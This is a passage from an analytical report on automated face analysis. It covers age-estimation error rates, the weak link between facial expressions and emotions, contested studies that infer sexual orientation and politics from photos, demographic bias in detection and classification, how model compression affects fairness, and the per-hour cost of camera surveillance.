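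In real tests, more minors pass than the bell curve suggests. At a threshold of 25, the best of the 33 algorithms passed 1.9% of 17-year-olds in the immigration portraits, the median one 7.8% and the worst 52%, compared with 0.8% in the illustration. Large overestimates are evidently more common than in the illustration, partly because some algorithms overestimate the ages of particular groups.

The average error is a poor guide to this risk. If one program always guesses three years too high, and another is exactly right for four people in five but 15 years too high for the fifth, both have a mean absolute error of 3 years. At a threshold of 25, though, the first passes no 17-year-olds and the second passes a fifth of them. In the evaluation, algorithms from ROC and the Lithuanian company Neurotechnology had the same error of 3.2 years for ages 18 to 24 in the immigration portraits, but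 ROC's passed 6.8% of 17-year-olds and Neurotechnology's passed 16.9%.

Operators can raise the threshold further. The next table compares two of the stronger algorithms, from the identity-verification companies Regula and Yoti:

| Algorithm and threshold | 17-year-olds wrongly passed | Adults wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Regula, 25 | 2.4% | 12.6% |
| Regula, 28 | 0.5% | 19.0% |
| Yoti, 25 | 6.7% | 9.2% |
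| Yoti, 28 | 1.9% | 15.2% |

The figures for adults give equal weight to each year of age from 18 to 71. Seven of those 54 ages are below 25, so under Challenge-25 even a perfect age estimator would stop 13% of adults. Most of the inconvenience therefore comes from the margin between 18 and 25, and more accurate software can reduce that part only if it lets operators lower the threshold. On a website whose visitors are mostly students, the share of adults stopped would be many times higher.

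By May 2026 the lowest false positive rate under Challenge-25 was 1.7%, give or take one percentage point, which Biometric Update attributes to a new algorithm from Dermalog. Dermalog's two earlier algorithms had passed 13% and 15% of 17-year-olds in the August 2025 results. The newer figure may include younger teenagers, who are easier to recognize as underage, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

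### Who gets the wrong estimate

A 17-year-old is much more likely than a 14-year-old to pass for 25. Regula's algorithm judged 0.1% of 14-year-olds and 2.4% of 17-year-olds to be 25 or older, so a test with many 14-year-olds will make an age check look more effective than a test with mainly 17-year-olds. The algorithm also judged 12% of 20-year-olds to be 25 or older, which matters for American alcohol sales, where the minimum age is 21. Errors in years generally grow with age. In the Mexican visa photographs, the best algorithm was wrong by about four months for babies under one and by 3.5 years for thirty-year-olds.

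Rijo (2026), in *Explaining facial age estimation*, points out that age estimation errors were higher for women than for men with every algorithm, dataset and age band in the first edition of the evaluation. Under Challenge-25, most algorithms also pass more girls than boys.

To compare ethnic groups, the agency uses region of birth as a stand-in, since its files do not record ethnicity reliably. NIST's *cognitec_001* (2026), a report card for a single algorithm, lists the countries in each region. East Africa, for example, consists of Ethiopia, Kenya, Somalia, Sudan and Tanzania. The next table shows the share of 17-year-olds whom four algorithms took to be at least 25:

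| Algorithm (date submitted) | Girls: East Africa | Girls: East Asia | Girls: East Europe | Boys: East Africa | Boys: East Asia | Boys: East Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regula (July 2025) | 7% | 1.3% | 2% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Yoti (July 2025) | 11% | 12% | 5% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 0.6% |
| Dermalog (January 2025) | 11% | 29% | 31% | 7% | 5.4% | 6% |
| Neurotechnology (October 2023) | 39% | 24% | 12% | 76% | 36% | 6% |

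No group has the worst results with every algorithm. Dermalog's algorithm overestimated the ages of East European girls the most, while Neurotechnology's passed three-quarters of East African boys. Hanaoka and colleagues found that boys born in Eastern Europe usually had the lowest rates. The differences between algorithms come at least partly from the software, since all four were tested on the same photographs.

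Which algorithm counts as fairest depends on how one measures the gap between groups. The evaluation uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality for which 0 means that all groups have the same error rate. One algorithm from the French company Idemia scores 0.75 for 17-year-old boys across six regions, but its error rates run only from 0% to 3%. The algorithm with the highest error rates scores 0.15, because it wrongly passes between 34% and 68% of boys from every region. The coefficient compares rates with their average, so a few errors can give an excellent algorithm a bad score. An operator would need to look at the error rates as well as the coefficient.

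An age check can let minors through when it overestimates their age and stop adults when it underestimates theirs, so the group whose minors pass too easily may also be the one whose adults have less trouble. Biometric Update reports that an algorithm the company Entrust submitted in 2026 wrongly stopped 6% of women and 12.8% of men. At an advertising screen, either error only produces the wrong advert and a slightly wrong tally.

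### From a facial movement to an emotion

Expression classifiers also run on cheap hardware. Zahid, Nishat and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Multi-Modal Embedded Vision Framework*, built a system from a Raspberry Pi 5, a USB camera and free software for about $162. It detects objects, recognises its owner and labels faces as angry, afraid, happy, sad, surprised or neutral. Classifying one expression takes about 80 milliseconds, and the whole system runs at 5.6 frames a second.

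The accuracy of the system's expression labels settled at 70–75%. The average precision for "happy" was only 0.68, so many of the faces that the system called happy had some other label. The AUC (area under the curve) for the same label was 0.97, meaning that a randomly chosen happy face had a 97% chance of getting a higher "happy" score than a randomly chosen face with another label. Precision can be low despite the high AUC because other faces outnumber happy ones, so mislabelling even a small share of them produces many false alarms. Fear had the lowest average precision, at 0.63. Zahid and colleagues attribute the difficulty with fear and surprise to shared movements such as raised brows and an open mouth.

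All these scores measure how well the output matches a label. To get from there to what a person feels, an operator needs a longer argument:

1. The software assigns the label that a human onlooker would assign, such as "angry" for a scowl.
2. People who are angry usually scowl (reliability).
3. People who scowl are usually angry (specificity).
4. Both hold across cultures and situations (generalisability).

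Engineering tests cover the first step. The other three are claims about people. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the psychological research on these claims. Its five authors, who had started from different positions on the question, concluded that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. However, adults in the studies scowled only about 30% of the times they were angry, and people also scowl when they are concentrating or have a stomach ache. The evidence that these patterns generalise was weaker still, especially from small, remote societies.

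A made-up example shows how much the third step can fail even when the others hold. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 shoppers are angry and 30% of them scowl, while 3% of the other 950 scowl because of the light or the small print. That makes 15 scowls from angry shoppers and about 28 from the rest. Software that recognised every scowl and labelled it as anger would be wrong nearly two times in three.

Later work supports the doubts about reliability. *Do Emotions Result in Their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) pooled studies that measured both people's emotions and their facial movements. The full predicted expression appeared in 13% of cases. Counting partial expressions and including studies that measured the face in other ways raised the figure to 23%. The link between emotion and expression was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise.

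Defenders of a stronger link between face and emotion reply that laboratories are poor places to find strong emotions. Cowen, Keltner and colleagues (2021), in *Sixteen Facial Expressions Occur in Similar Contexts Worldwide*, used a neural network to classify expressions in six million videos from 144 countries. Particular expressions tended to occur with particular kinds of event, such as weddings or fireworks, and about 70% of these associations were common to the twelve world regions they compared. That result would be hard to explain if facial movements were arbitrary.

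But the study does not fully support the operator's argument, because the network learned from annotators' impressions and nobody asked the people in the videos what they felt. Even a real association across six million videos can be too weak to diagnose one person from one frame. A screen that counts smiles in front of an advert may measure something useful, provided that its owner reports them as smiles rather than as feelings. Doubt about reading feelings from faces is one reason the EU restricts emotion recognition in some settings.

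### Sexual orientation and politics

A smile is visible, but it is less clear what a face could show about sexual orientation or political views. This is why two studies of these traits by the psychologist Michal Kosinski caused so much argument.

For *Deep Neural Networks Are More Accurate Than Humans at Detecting Sexual Orientation From Facial Images*, Wang and Kosinski (2018) collected 35,326 pictures from an American dating website. All the subjects were white, and half were gay, as judged by the sex of the partners they said they were looking for. The researchers ran an existing face recognition model on each picture to get a faceprint, then fitted a simple statistical model to the faceprints.

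Given one picture of a gay man and one of a straight man, the model correctly identified the gay man 81% of the time. For pairs of women, it was right 71% of the time. Human judges were right 61% of the time for men and 54% for women. With five pictures of each person, the model's accuracy rose to 91% for men and 83% for women.

These percentages are AUCs, which are easily misread as the share of people the model classifies correctly. Wang and Kosinski also simulated a more realistic group of 1,000 men, about 70 of them gay, with five pictures of each. Of the 100 men with the highest scores, 47 were gay, as were nine of the top ten. The model was far too inaccurate to classify a whole crowd, but it could produce a short list that was mostly right. In a country that prosecutes gay people, either the misclassifications or the short list could do great harm.

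The model's accuracy does not show which features it relied on. Wang and Kosinski argued that some of the signal lay in the fixed shape of the face, and they linked it to a theory about hormones before birth. Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell (2018) offered a rival explanation in *Do Algorithms Reveal Sexual Orientation or Just Expose Our Stereotypes?* People choose their dating pictures, and gay and straight people may differ on average in grooming, glasses and camera angle. A camera held low makes the jaw look larger, so an apparent difference in bone structure can come from the camera angle.

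The three surveyed about 8,000 Americans to see how well such choices predicted sexual orientation. Given one lesbian and one straight woman, they could guess which was which 63% of the time from a single question about eyeshadow. Seven yes-or-no questions about make-up, hair, glasses and outdoor work raised this to 70%, about the same as the network's result for women from one picture. Superficial cues could therefore account for the network's result, though the comparison doesn't show that the network used them.

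Leuner (2019) repeated the experiment with 20,910 different dating pictures in *A Replication Study*. The neural network reached 68% for men and 77% for women, whereas the original experiment scored higher for men. A model that received only heavily blurred pictures, with little left but colour and brightness, still reached 63% and 72%, which counts against an explanation based on facial structure. However, Leuner found no correlation between head pose and sexual orientation, and deliberate changes to make-up, glasses or facial hair had little effect on the predictions. The pictures do contain a signal, but neither side has established how much of it comes from the face.

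Kosinski (2021) applied a similar method to politics in *Facial Recognition Technology Can Expose Political Orientation From Naturalistic Facial Images*. The sample was far larger, with more than a million people from the United States, Canada and Britain, and the pictures came from Facebook and a dating website. The model correctly identified the conservative in 72% of liberal–conservative pairs, compared with 55% for people in earlier research. Part of the model's accuracy comes from demographics, because older people, men and white people in the sample were more often conservative. Among pairs of the same age, sex and ethnicity, accuracy fell to 69%.

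Kosinski also tested whether pose and expression could explain the rest. Head orientation alone gave 58% accuracy and expression alone 57%, both well below the full result. However, this rules out only the features he measured. Hairstyle, lighting and picture quality can also vary with where people live and who they socialize with, and a faceprint can capture some of that variation.

A better test removes the subjects' control over the picture. Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang (2024) photographed 591 people in a laboratory with neutral expressions, fixed poses and no jewellery or make-up. After they adjusted for age, gender and ethnicity, the model's predictions correlated with people's scores on a political questionnaire at 0.22, about the same as human raters' guesses at 0.21. A correlation of 0.22 means that the predictions account for about 5% of the variation in scores. A plain photograph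 therefore seems to contain some information about a person's politics, but far too little to predict how one passer-by votes.

Which of the rival explanations is right affects what a person can do to avoid being classified. If the classifier relies on her glasses, she can change them, provided she knows this, but she can do little about her jaw. The operator gains the same information either way. A street camera loses one source of information because passers-by haven't chosen their pose or picked their best picture, so results from dating profiles may not carry over.

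### Labelling faces without training a classifier

Until recently, developers who wanted to classify a new attribute had to collect labelled faces and train a model on them. Vision-language models, which learn from pictures together with text, make this unnecessary. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) described an early one, CLIP. CLIP converts a picture and several written descriptions into lists of numbers and picks the description whose list is closest to the picture's, so a developer can make an age classifier just by writing out the age bands.

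Radford and colleagues tested CLIP on FairFace, a collection of faces balanced by ethnic group. Without training on FairFace's labels, CLIP matched the gender label for more than 95% of faces and the age-band label for between 50% and 60%. The labels record annotators' impressions, so the high figure for gender shows that CLIP usually agrees with onlookers, whose impressions may differ from how the subjects would have described themselves.

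Newer models answer questions in sentences. *FaceXBench* (Narayan, VS and Patel, 2025) tested 28 such models on 5,000 multiple-choice questions about faces, covering tasks such as age, expression and recognition. Even the best models, including two commercial ones, got a large share of the questions wrong. The models date from 2024, and their successors are considerably stronger in general, but that does not guarantee a low error rate at an age gate.

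Some of these models are small enough for a phone. The smallest model in *SmolVLM* (Marafioti, Zohar and colleagues, 2025) has 256 million parameters and runs in less than a gigabyte of graphics memory. It still has about 1,900 times as many parameters as Google's small face detector and writes its answer one piece at a time, so it is better suited to answering an occasional question about a face than to labelling every frame. A developer could also use a large model to label pictures in bulk and train a small, fast classifier on the results.

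A developer who pays for 10,000 labels has to decide what "trustworthy" or "wealthy" means and who will judge it. With a vision-language model, an operator can type either word and get an answer for every passer-by without collecting labels or making those decisions. The answers are based on the associations between faces and words in the training data, and there is no reference data, such as birth dates or questionnaire responses, to check them against unless someone collects it.

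## Unequal errors and imposed categories

People use the word "bias" for at least four different problems with face analysis. A detector may miss faces more often in some groups than in others. A classifier may give some groups the wrong label more often. The available categories may not fit a person, as when software offers only "male" and "female" for someone who is neither. And operators may put more cameras around some people than others. Better software can reduce missed faces and wrong labels, but it can't choose a label that isn't on its list, and it doesn't change where operators put cameras.

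The problems also interact because the classifier only labels faces that the detector finds. A test of the classifier can therefore leave out the people for whom the system works worst.

### Missed faces

In *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection*, Dooley, Wei and colleagues (2022) tested three commercial detectors, from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and three academic ones. They degraded each of 66,662 photographs in 15 ways, such as blur, snow and digital noise, at five strengths, producing about five million images. They then compared the boxes a detector drew on each degraded image with those it drew on the clean original. The score measures how much degradation changes a detector's output. It is not a miss rate, because a face the detector missed in both versions doesn't count against it.

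In 19 of the 24 combinations of detector and dataset, the boxes changed more for people whom annotators perceived as masculine, and in four, for people perceived as feminine. The detectors always did worse on the oldest people than on middle-aged people. In the only dataset that recorded skin type, all six detectors did worse on darker-skinned people, although this gap disappeared in dim light. The gaps were about as large in the commercial detectors as in the academic ones.

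A newer test measures misses directly. Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026), in *WIDER-FAIR*, labelled the faces in 16,256 pictures from the WIDER FACE benchmark by perceived ethnicity and sex. They trained YOLOv5, a widely used detector, several times, leaving one ethnic group out of the training pictures each time. Every version then faced the same test pictures, which the researchers had chosen so that they were equally difficult for each group. The table shows the share of faces that each version found:

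| Group left out of training | Asian faces | Black faces | Indian faces | White faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 92.0% | 85.7% | 91.5% | 89.5% |
| Black | 91.1% | 83.5% | 92.0% | 90.0% |
| Indian | 90.8% | 86.5% | 92.0% | 89.4% |

Every version of the detector missed between 13% and 17% of Black faces and between 8% and 11% of the others. Leaving Black people out of the training pictures lowered their detection rate by two or three percentage points. But the version trained on no Asian faces found 92% of them, more than either of the other two versions, so the gap isn't simply a matter of which faces the detector was trained on.

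A single annotator supplied all the labels behind these figures, and the researchers removed every picture that contained a very small, very blurred or mostly hidden face. The results therefore don't show how large the gap would be for people across the street. Moussi and colleagues also found men's faces slightly harder to detect than women's, as Dooley and colleagues had. Earlier studies disagreed about sex but agreed that detectors do worse on darker-skinned people.

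Evaluators can also hide misses unintentionally by dropping images in which no face was detected. In *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026), a study of software that compares faces in criminal investigations, the SCRFD detector on its own found no face in 14.9% of the images. Adding a second detector cut this to 3.4%. By default, another system rejected faces whose eyes were too close together in the picture, which excluded 22% of the images, mostly small faces from CCTV. The study found large differences between ethnic groups on CCTV images but negligible ones on passport photographs. Dropping images without a detected face can therefore remove the ones on which groups differ most.

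### A visitor count with two miss rates

Suppose a shop has two branches, North and South, each with 10,000 visitors a week. Black people make up 10% of visitors at North and 70% at South. The cameras miss 15% of Black visitors and 9% of everyone else, roughly as in the table above. At North they count 850 of the 1,000 Black visitors and 8,190 of the 9,000 others. At South they count 5,950 of the 7,000 Black visitors and 2,730 of the 3,000 others. The second row below assumes a darker entrance or a more distant camera, and its miss rates are also made up.

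| Miss rate, Black visitors and others | Count at North | Count at South | South looks quieter by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% and 9% | 9,040 | 8,680 | 4% |
| 40% and 20% | 7,800 | 6,600 | 15% |

An owner who allots staff by these counts would give South too few. Scaling both counts by the same factor would not help, because the percentage difference would stay the same. Correcting the counts would require knowing the ethnic mix at each door. To learn that, the owner would have to survey the visitors or have software guess their ethnicity, so a fairer count could require more intrusive analysis.

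A counter that follows people through many frames will miss a smaller share of them than it would in a single frame. If it missed 15% of faces in each frame, and the misses were independent, only 0.3% of people would go unseen in three frames. But the misses are not independent, since a face in shadow is usually still in shadow a moment later.

### Wrong labels

The best-known audit of face classifiers concerns gender. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested commercial software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ on official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. The politicians came from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries with many women in parliament and, between them, a wide range of skin tones. In two existing benchmarks, 80% and 86% of the people had lighter skin, so a program could do badly on darker faces and still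 get a high score. The new set was close to evenly split, and the error rates were as follows:

| Software, 2017 | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

Skin type alone does not explain these results, since Face++ did better on darker men than on any other group. The African portraits were on average of lower quality than the European ones, so Buolamwini and Gebru separately checked the South African pictures, which were consistent in quality and included people with both lighter and darker skin. In that set, Microsoft's software misclassified 23.8% of darker women and no one else. The cause could still be something correlated with skin type, such as hairstyles or face shapes that were rare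 in the training data.

Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing*. All three companies had already responded with new versions, whose error rates for darker women were between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points lower. The gap in error rates between the best and worst groups had shrunk to 1.5 points for Microsoft but was still 16.7 points for IBM. Software from Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not covered, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker women, respectively. The follow-up's error rates exclude any face that the software failed to detect.

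Those products are now far out of date, but the pattern persists. Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues (2026), in *CIFA*, trained two standard image networks to classify gender on three public datasets and split the test faces by demographic group and by conditions such as lighting, picture quality and glasses. Overall accuracy ranged from 92% to 99%. The largest gap was in a network that scored 92.3% overall but 65.9% on its worst group.

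The worst-scoring of many small groups will always look bad partly by chance. The 65.9% figure matches 29 correct answers out of 44, and a few more or fewer correct answers would change it noticeably. Still, a group of that size would almost never score so low by chance if its true accuracy were 92%.

Aslam and colleagues then tried six ways of reducing the gaps, including showing the network more examples from rare groups and penalising mistakes on those groups more heavily. No method worked best in every case. The method that narrowed the largest gap most cut it from 26.4 points to 16.7. It raised the worst group's accuracy by 6.8 points but lowered overall accuracy by 2.9, so nearly a third of the narrowing came from the drop in overall accuracy.

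Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, tested three free, downloadable gender classifiers on computer-generated faces. These also misclassified women's faces much more often than men's, especially faces generated from prompts such as "untrustworthy". However, the study treated the gender named in the prompt as correct, so some of the errors may lie in the generated pictures. Age estimators also have larger errors for women and for people from some regions, as NIST's results showed.

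In these audits, attribute classifiers label women less accurately than men, whereas face detectors tend to perform slightly worse on men. A system's performance on one task is therefore a poor predictor of its performance on the other, even though both run on the same camera.

### How shrinking a model can hurt rare groups

An overall error rate is a weighted average:

overall error = Σ (group's share of the test pictures × group's error rate)

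If a group makes up 2% of the pictures and its error rate triples from 10% to 30%, the overall rate rises by only 0.4 points. A developer comparing a compressed model with the original could easily accept such a small increase.

There is also a reason to expect the damage to be uneven. Training ends near the point where no small change to the weights would reduce the average loss, the measure of error that training minimises. A group's gradient shows how fast its own loss changes as the weights change. With one group at 98% of the data and another at 2%, the gradients at that point satisfy

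0.98 × (majority gradient) + 0.02 × (minority gradient) ≈ 0

Unless both are zero, the minority's gradient is 49 times as large as the majority's and points the opposite way. A slight disturbance from rounding or removing weights can therefore change the minority's loss 49 times as much as the majority's, for better or worse. Retraining the pruned network then minimises the average loss again, with fewer weights available to fit unusual cases. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026), a study of speech models, cites earlier research that attributes pruning's unequal effects to both unequal gradients and distance from the decision boundary, the line at which a model switches from one label to another. If a group's faces lie closer to that line, a small shift changes more of their labels.

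Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, tested this on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. They trained networks to recognise blond hair, because blond men made up only 0.85% of the training pictures and blond women 14%. They then removed up to 99% of the weights. The table compares the full networks with those that had lost 95%, using rates worked out from the relative changes the researchers report:

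| Measure | Full network | 95% of weights removed |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 94.7% | 93.4% |
| Other men wrongly labelled blond | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| Other women wrongly labelled blond | 4.1% | 4.4% |
| Blond men missed | 62.7% | 67.9% |
| Blond women missed | 19.1% | 26.8% |

Hooker and colleagues conclude that compression amplifies existing bias, and they stress false positives, which rose by half for men and by 6% for women. But women still had more false positives than men. The share of blonds whom the network missed also rose more for women than for men, although the network was missing most blond men even before compression. The results show that a 1.3-point drop in overall accuracy can hide much larger changes in error rates. Whether those changes widen the gap between men and women depends on which error one counts.

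Tests on expression classifiers also gave mixed results. In *The Effect of Model Compression on Fairness in Facial Expression Recognition*, Stoychev and Gunes (2022) compressed classifiers trained on two datasets. On CK+, a small laboratory collection, removing 10% of the weights widened the accuracy gap between men and women from 2.4 to 15.6 points, according to the survey *Model Compression Techniques in Biometrics Applications* (2024). Storing the weights in 8 bits left fairness on CK+ about the same. On the other dataset, RAF-DB, compression did not seem to widen the gaps by gender, race or age.

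For *Compressed Models Decompress Race Biases*, Neto, Caldeira and colleagues (2023) examined recognition models. Their results separate the effect of using a small network from the effect of rounding its weights. MobileFaceNet is a network designed for phones, and ResNet-100 is a large one:

| Model | Bits per weight | Caucasian | Indian | Asian | African | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
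| ResNet-100 | 32 | 99.7% | 98.9% | 98.5% | 99.0% | 1.2 points |
| MobileFaceNet | 32 | 95.2% | 92.0% | 89.9% | 90.2% | 5.3 points |
| MobileFaceNet | 8 | 95.3% | 91.6% | 89.3% | 90.1% | 6.1 points |
| MobileFaceNet | 6 | 90.1% | 86.5% | 82.9% | 83.2% | 7.2 points |

Choosing the small network added about four percentage points to the gap. Going to 8 bits added less than one more, while lowering average accuracy by only 0.3 points and slightly raising accuracy for Caucasian faces. The small models had larger gaps in percentage points, which determine how many people a system fails, but ResNet-100 had a larger relative gap. Its error rate for Asian faces was more than four times its rate for Caucasian faces, compared with about twice for the full-precision MobileFaceNet.

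Balanced training data did not prevent unequal losses. Neto and colleagues trained a network on equal numbers of people from the four groups, then reduced it to 8 bits using pictures from the same set. The network lost 2.4 points for African faces and 1.6 for Caucasian ones. Using computer-generated faces to set the rounding usually did less harm, but the researchers could not say why.

Later work suggests that the amount of pruning matters. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) tested networks that label attributes such as smiling or a moustache. According to *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, the 2023 study found that moderate pruning need not increase bias, but that gaps appeared for some groups once most of the weights were removed. The general effect of compression on bias is still an open question, according to the speech study.

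The most recent evidence comes from neighbouring fields. *FairQuant* (2026), on medical images, starts from the finding that giving every layer the same low precision can reduce accuracy for the worst-served group, so it varies the number of bits across layers. *Gone With the Bits* (2025) tested nine methods of compressing images, rather than models. At low data rates, all nine distorted African people's skin and hair types and Asian people's eye types more than other features. A camera that sends heavily compressed face crops to a server could therefore introduce bias before any classifier runs.

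The same doubt applies to small face detectors. When Kaparinos and Mezaris pruned EResFD, its scores on WIDER FACE fell, but the benchmark had no demographic labels, so they couldn't tell which groups were affected most. Moussi and colleagues have since added such labels to about half of its pictures, so a developer could repeat the test by group. However, the labels leave out small and blurred faces, which small detectors are most likely to miss.

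### Categories that do not fit

A classifier with the labels "male" and "female" gives one of them to every face. Keyes (2018), in *The Misgendering Machines*, reviewed research papers on automatic gender recognition and found that nearly all treated gender as binary and most treated it as unchanging. Commercial products followed the same design. Buolamwini and Gebru noted that none of the companies they audited explained whether its software was meant to report gender identity or biological sex, so a transgender woman could be right to call the label "male" an error while the supplier denies it.

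Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019) measured the consequences in *How Computers See Gender* by running Instagram pictures through commercial services and comparing the results with the gender each owner had stated in a hashtag. The services assigned the matching label to about 98% of the people who had tagged themselves as women or men, 87% of the trans women and 71% of the trans men. They assigned it to none of the people who described themselves as non-binary, agender or genderqueer, because they had no labels for those genders.

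More training data might raise the figures for trans men and trans women, but not the zero for non-binary people. Adding a third label would do little, because someone's appearance need not reveal that they are non-binary. Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham (2018) interviewed 13 transgender people for *Gender Recognition or Gender Reductionism?* and found that they overwhelmingly disliked the technology. Many objected to the task itself rather than the error rate, because they doubted that software could judge something so personal from the outside at all.

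Benchmarks tend to hide this problem. Moussi and colleagues let their annotator mark a face as "undetermined" or "other", then discarded every picture containing such a face. This avoids forcing a doubtful label on anyone, but it also removes from the test the people whom the categories do not fit. A shop cannot exclude visitors from its camera's view this way, though its owner can let the software return "unknown" or switch the gender label off.

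Researchers also disagree about how to label race. Buolamwini and Gebru used skin type instead, because people whom Americans call Black have many different skin tones and because racial categories differ between countries and change over time. A test made up of lighter-skinned Black people would not show how software treats those with darker skin. Skin type also relates more directly to the camera, since manufacturers have often tuned default settings to lighter skin. The scale Buolamwini and Gebru used comes from dermatology, where it helps doctors judge the risk of skin cancer, and three of its six types cover people usually seen as White.

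Moussi and colleagues chose ethnicity because skin tone is hard to judge in ordinary photographs. Barack Obama's skin tone looks different in two of their pictures because the lighting differs. They add that EU law protects people from discrimination by racial or ethnic origin, not by skin tone.

Skin type is more useful for finding out whether a camera underexposes some faces, and ethnicity for showing that a legally protected group gets worse service. Both labels usually record an annotator's impression, but an auditor needs one of them to compare error rates between groups. One can accept such labels in an audit that uses pictures of people who consented, and still object to a screen that assigns an ethnicity to every passer-by.

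### Would equal accuracy remove the objection?

Audits like *Gender Shades* invite a simple answer from suppliers, which is to fix the errors. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. What is wrong with face analysis is that it makes more mistakes about some groups than about others.
2. Developers can make the error rates equal.
3. Once they have done so, nothing is left to object to.

The evidence for the second step is mixed. Microsoft closed most of the gap in its error rates between groups on one benchmark in little over a year, so large differences are not inevitable. But developers can equalise errors only between groups that somebody has labelled, and Aslam and colleagues found their worst results by combining race and age with lighting and picture quality. Equal error rates are also a weak goal on their own, since a detector could achieve them by missing more white faces.

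The argument fails at its first step, which ignores both the categories the software uses and where the cameras are. Software can be equally accurate for men and women and still have no label for a non-binary person. Sheng, Yao and Goel (2021), in *Surveilling Surveillance*, searched street-level photographs of ten large American cities and found more cameras in neighbourhoods with larger shares of non-white residents, even after allowing for land use. Suppose people in one district pass 20 cameras a day, people in another pass five, and the software mislabels 5% of faces in both. The error rates are equal, but on average someone in the first district gets a wrong label every day, and someone in the second gets one every four days. Perfect software would eliminate the wrong labels, but people in the first district would still be labelled 20 times a day and people in the second five times.

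Some critics go further and argue that better accuracy makes things worse, because it makes surveillance of everyone more effective. The programmer Nabil Hassein argued in *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition* (2017) that Black people had no reason to help improve a technology that the police would use to watch them. Buolamwini and Gebru themselves cite research showing that African Americans are more likely than others to be subjected to police face searches. In the example of the two branches, cutting the miss rate for Black visitors at South from 15% to 9% would give the owner a more accurate count, but the cameras would also analyse 420 more Black visitors a week, which would be worse for any who did not want the camera there.

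This reply is strong where the subject gains nothing from the analysis, as at an advertising screen, but weaker where a miss harms the subject. A newsroom's blurring tool that misses darker faces exposes the people it should protect, and an age check that fails to find a customer's face may turn her away. A miss can keep someone out of a system's records, but inaccurate software can also produce false matches, so it doesn't reliably shield people from the police. Officers in Detroit arrested Robert Williams, an innocent Black man, after a recognition system wrongly matched him with a picture from a surveillance camera.

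So accuracy matters most when a decision about a person depends on the output. In those cases, unequal errors are a good reason to stop using a system, but equal error rates alone don't justify using one. Buolamwini and Gebru wrote in their original paper that accountability should also include ways for people to consent and to seek redress, which measuring error rates does not provide.

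## What cheap face analysis does to the cost of watching people

The number of cameras a person passes in a day depends partly on what each one costs to run. Few shops would pay somebody to stand at the door and note the age of every passer-by, but a shop that can get some of the same information from a $15 part might put one beside every shelf.

One way to compare methods of watching is by the person-hour, meaning one person in view for one hour:

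cost per person-hour = (hardware + energy + network or server fees + labour, all per hour) ÷ average number of people in view

### One screen, three ways of watching

Suppose that 480 people an hour pass the screen by the shop door and that each is in view for 15 seconds. That adds up to 7,200 seconds, or two person-hours, so on average two people are in view at any moment. The screen runs for 12 hours a day, which is 360 hours in a 30-day month and 4,320 hours in twelve such months.

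A human counter at an assumed wage of $15 an hour costs $7.50 per person-hour.

A camera could instead send one picture a second to Amazon's cloud service, Rekognition. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition pricing* gives a price for face detection of $0.001 per picture for the first million in a month and $0.0008 for the next four million. One picture a second comes to 1,296,000 a month:

1,000,000 × $0.001 + 296,000 × $0.0008 = $1,236.80

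That is $3.44 an hour over 360 hours, or $1.72 per person-hour. The camera adds a fraction of a cent. These figures assume the shop sends the pictures over its existing internet connection, although at 50 kilobytes each they would total 65 gigabytes a month.

A local module that detects faces costs about $15 and draws at most half a watt. If it lasts only a year, the hardware costs 0.35 cents an hour, and electricity at an assumed 20 cents per kilowatt-hour adds 0.01 cents. The computer that drives the screen can read the module's output, so there is nothing else to buy.

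The module only reports faces and their positions. To get labels as well, the shop would need something like the $162 Raspberry Pi system that classifies expressions. Assuming that system draws ten watts, it would cost about four cents an hour.

| Method | Main expense | Cost per hour | Cost per person-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human counter | Wages | $15.00 | $7.50 |
| Cloud service, one picture a second | Fee per picture | $3.44 | $1.72 |
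| Small computer that labels faces | Hardware | $0.04 | $0.02 |
| Local module that detects faces | Hardware | $0.0036 | $0.0018 |

The human counter costs about 4,200 times as much as the module, and the cloud service about 960 times as much. A different wage or a longer-lived module would change these ratios but not the ranking.

The cloud service also charges for each picture it analyzes. At seven pictures a second, the monthly bill would be about $6,640, or $18.45 an hour, more than the human counter's wage. This gives the operator a reason to analyze fewer pictures and to switch the analysis off when it isn't useful. An operator who owns the module has almost no such reason, because extra readings cost next to nothing.

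For a small user such as a single shop, this difference comes from running the model on its own hardware, not from cheaper cloud services. The first million pictures a month already cost $0.001 each in 2021, according to AWS's *Amazon Rekognition reduces pricing of all Image APIs by up to 38%* (2021).

### The Person Sensor and its replacement

In October 2022, the engineer Pete Warden announced the Person Sensor, a $10 board with a camera and a small processor, in *Launching Useful Sensors!*. According to the manual from Useful Sensors, Warden's start-up, the board drew about 150 milliwatts and took about seven readings a second. Running it continuously for a year would use 1.3 kilowatt-hours, which would cost about 26 cents at the electricity price assumed above.

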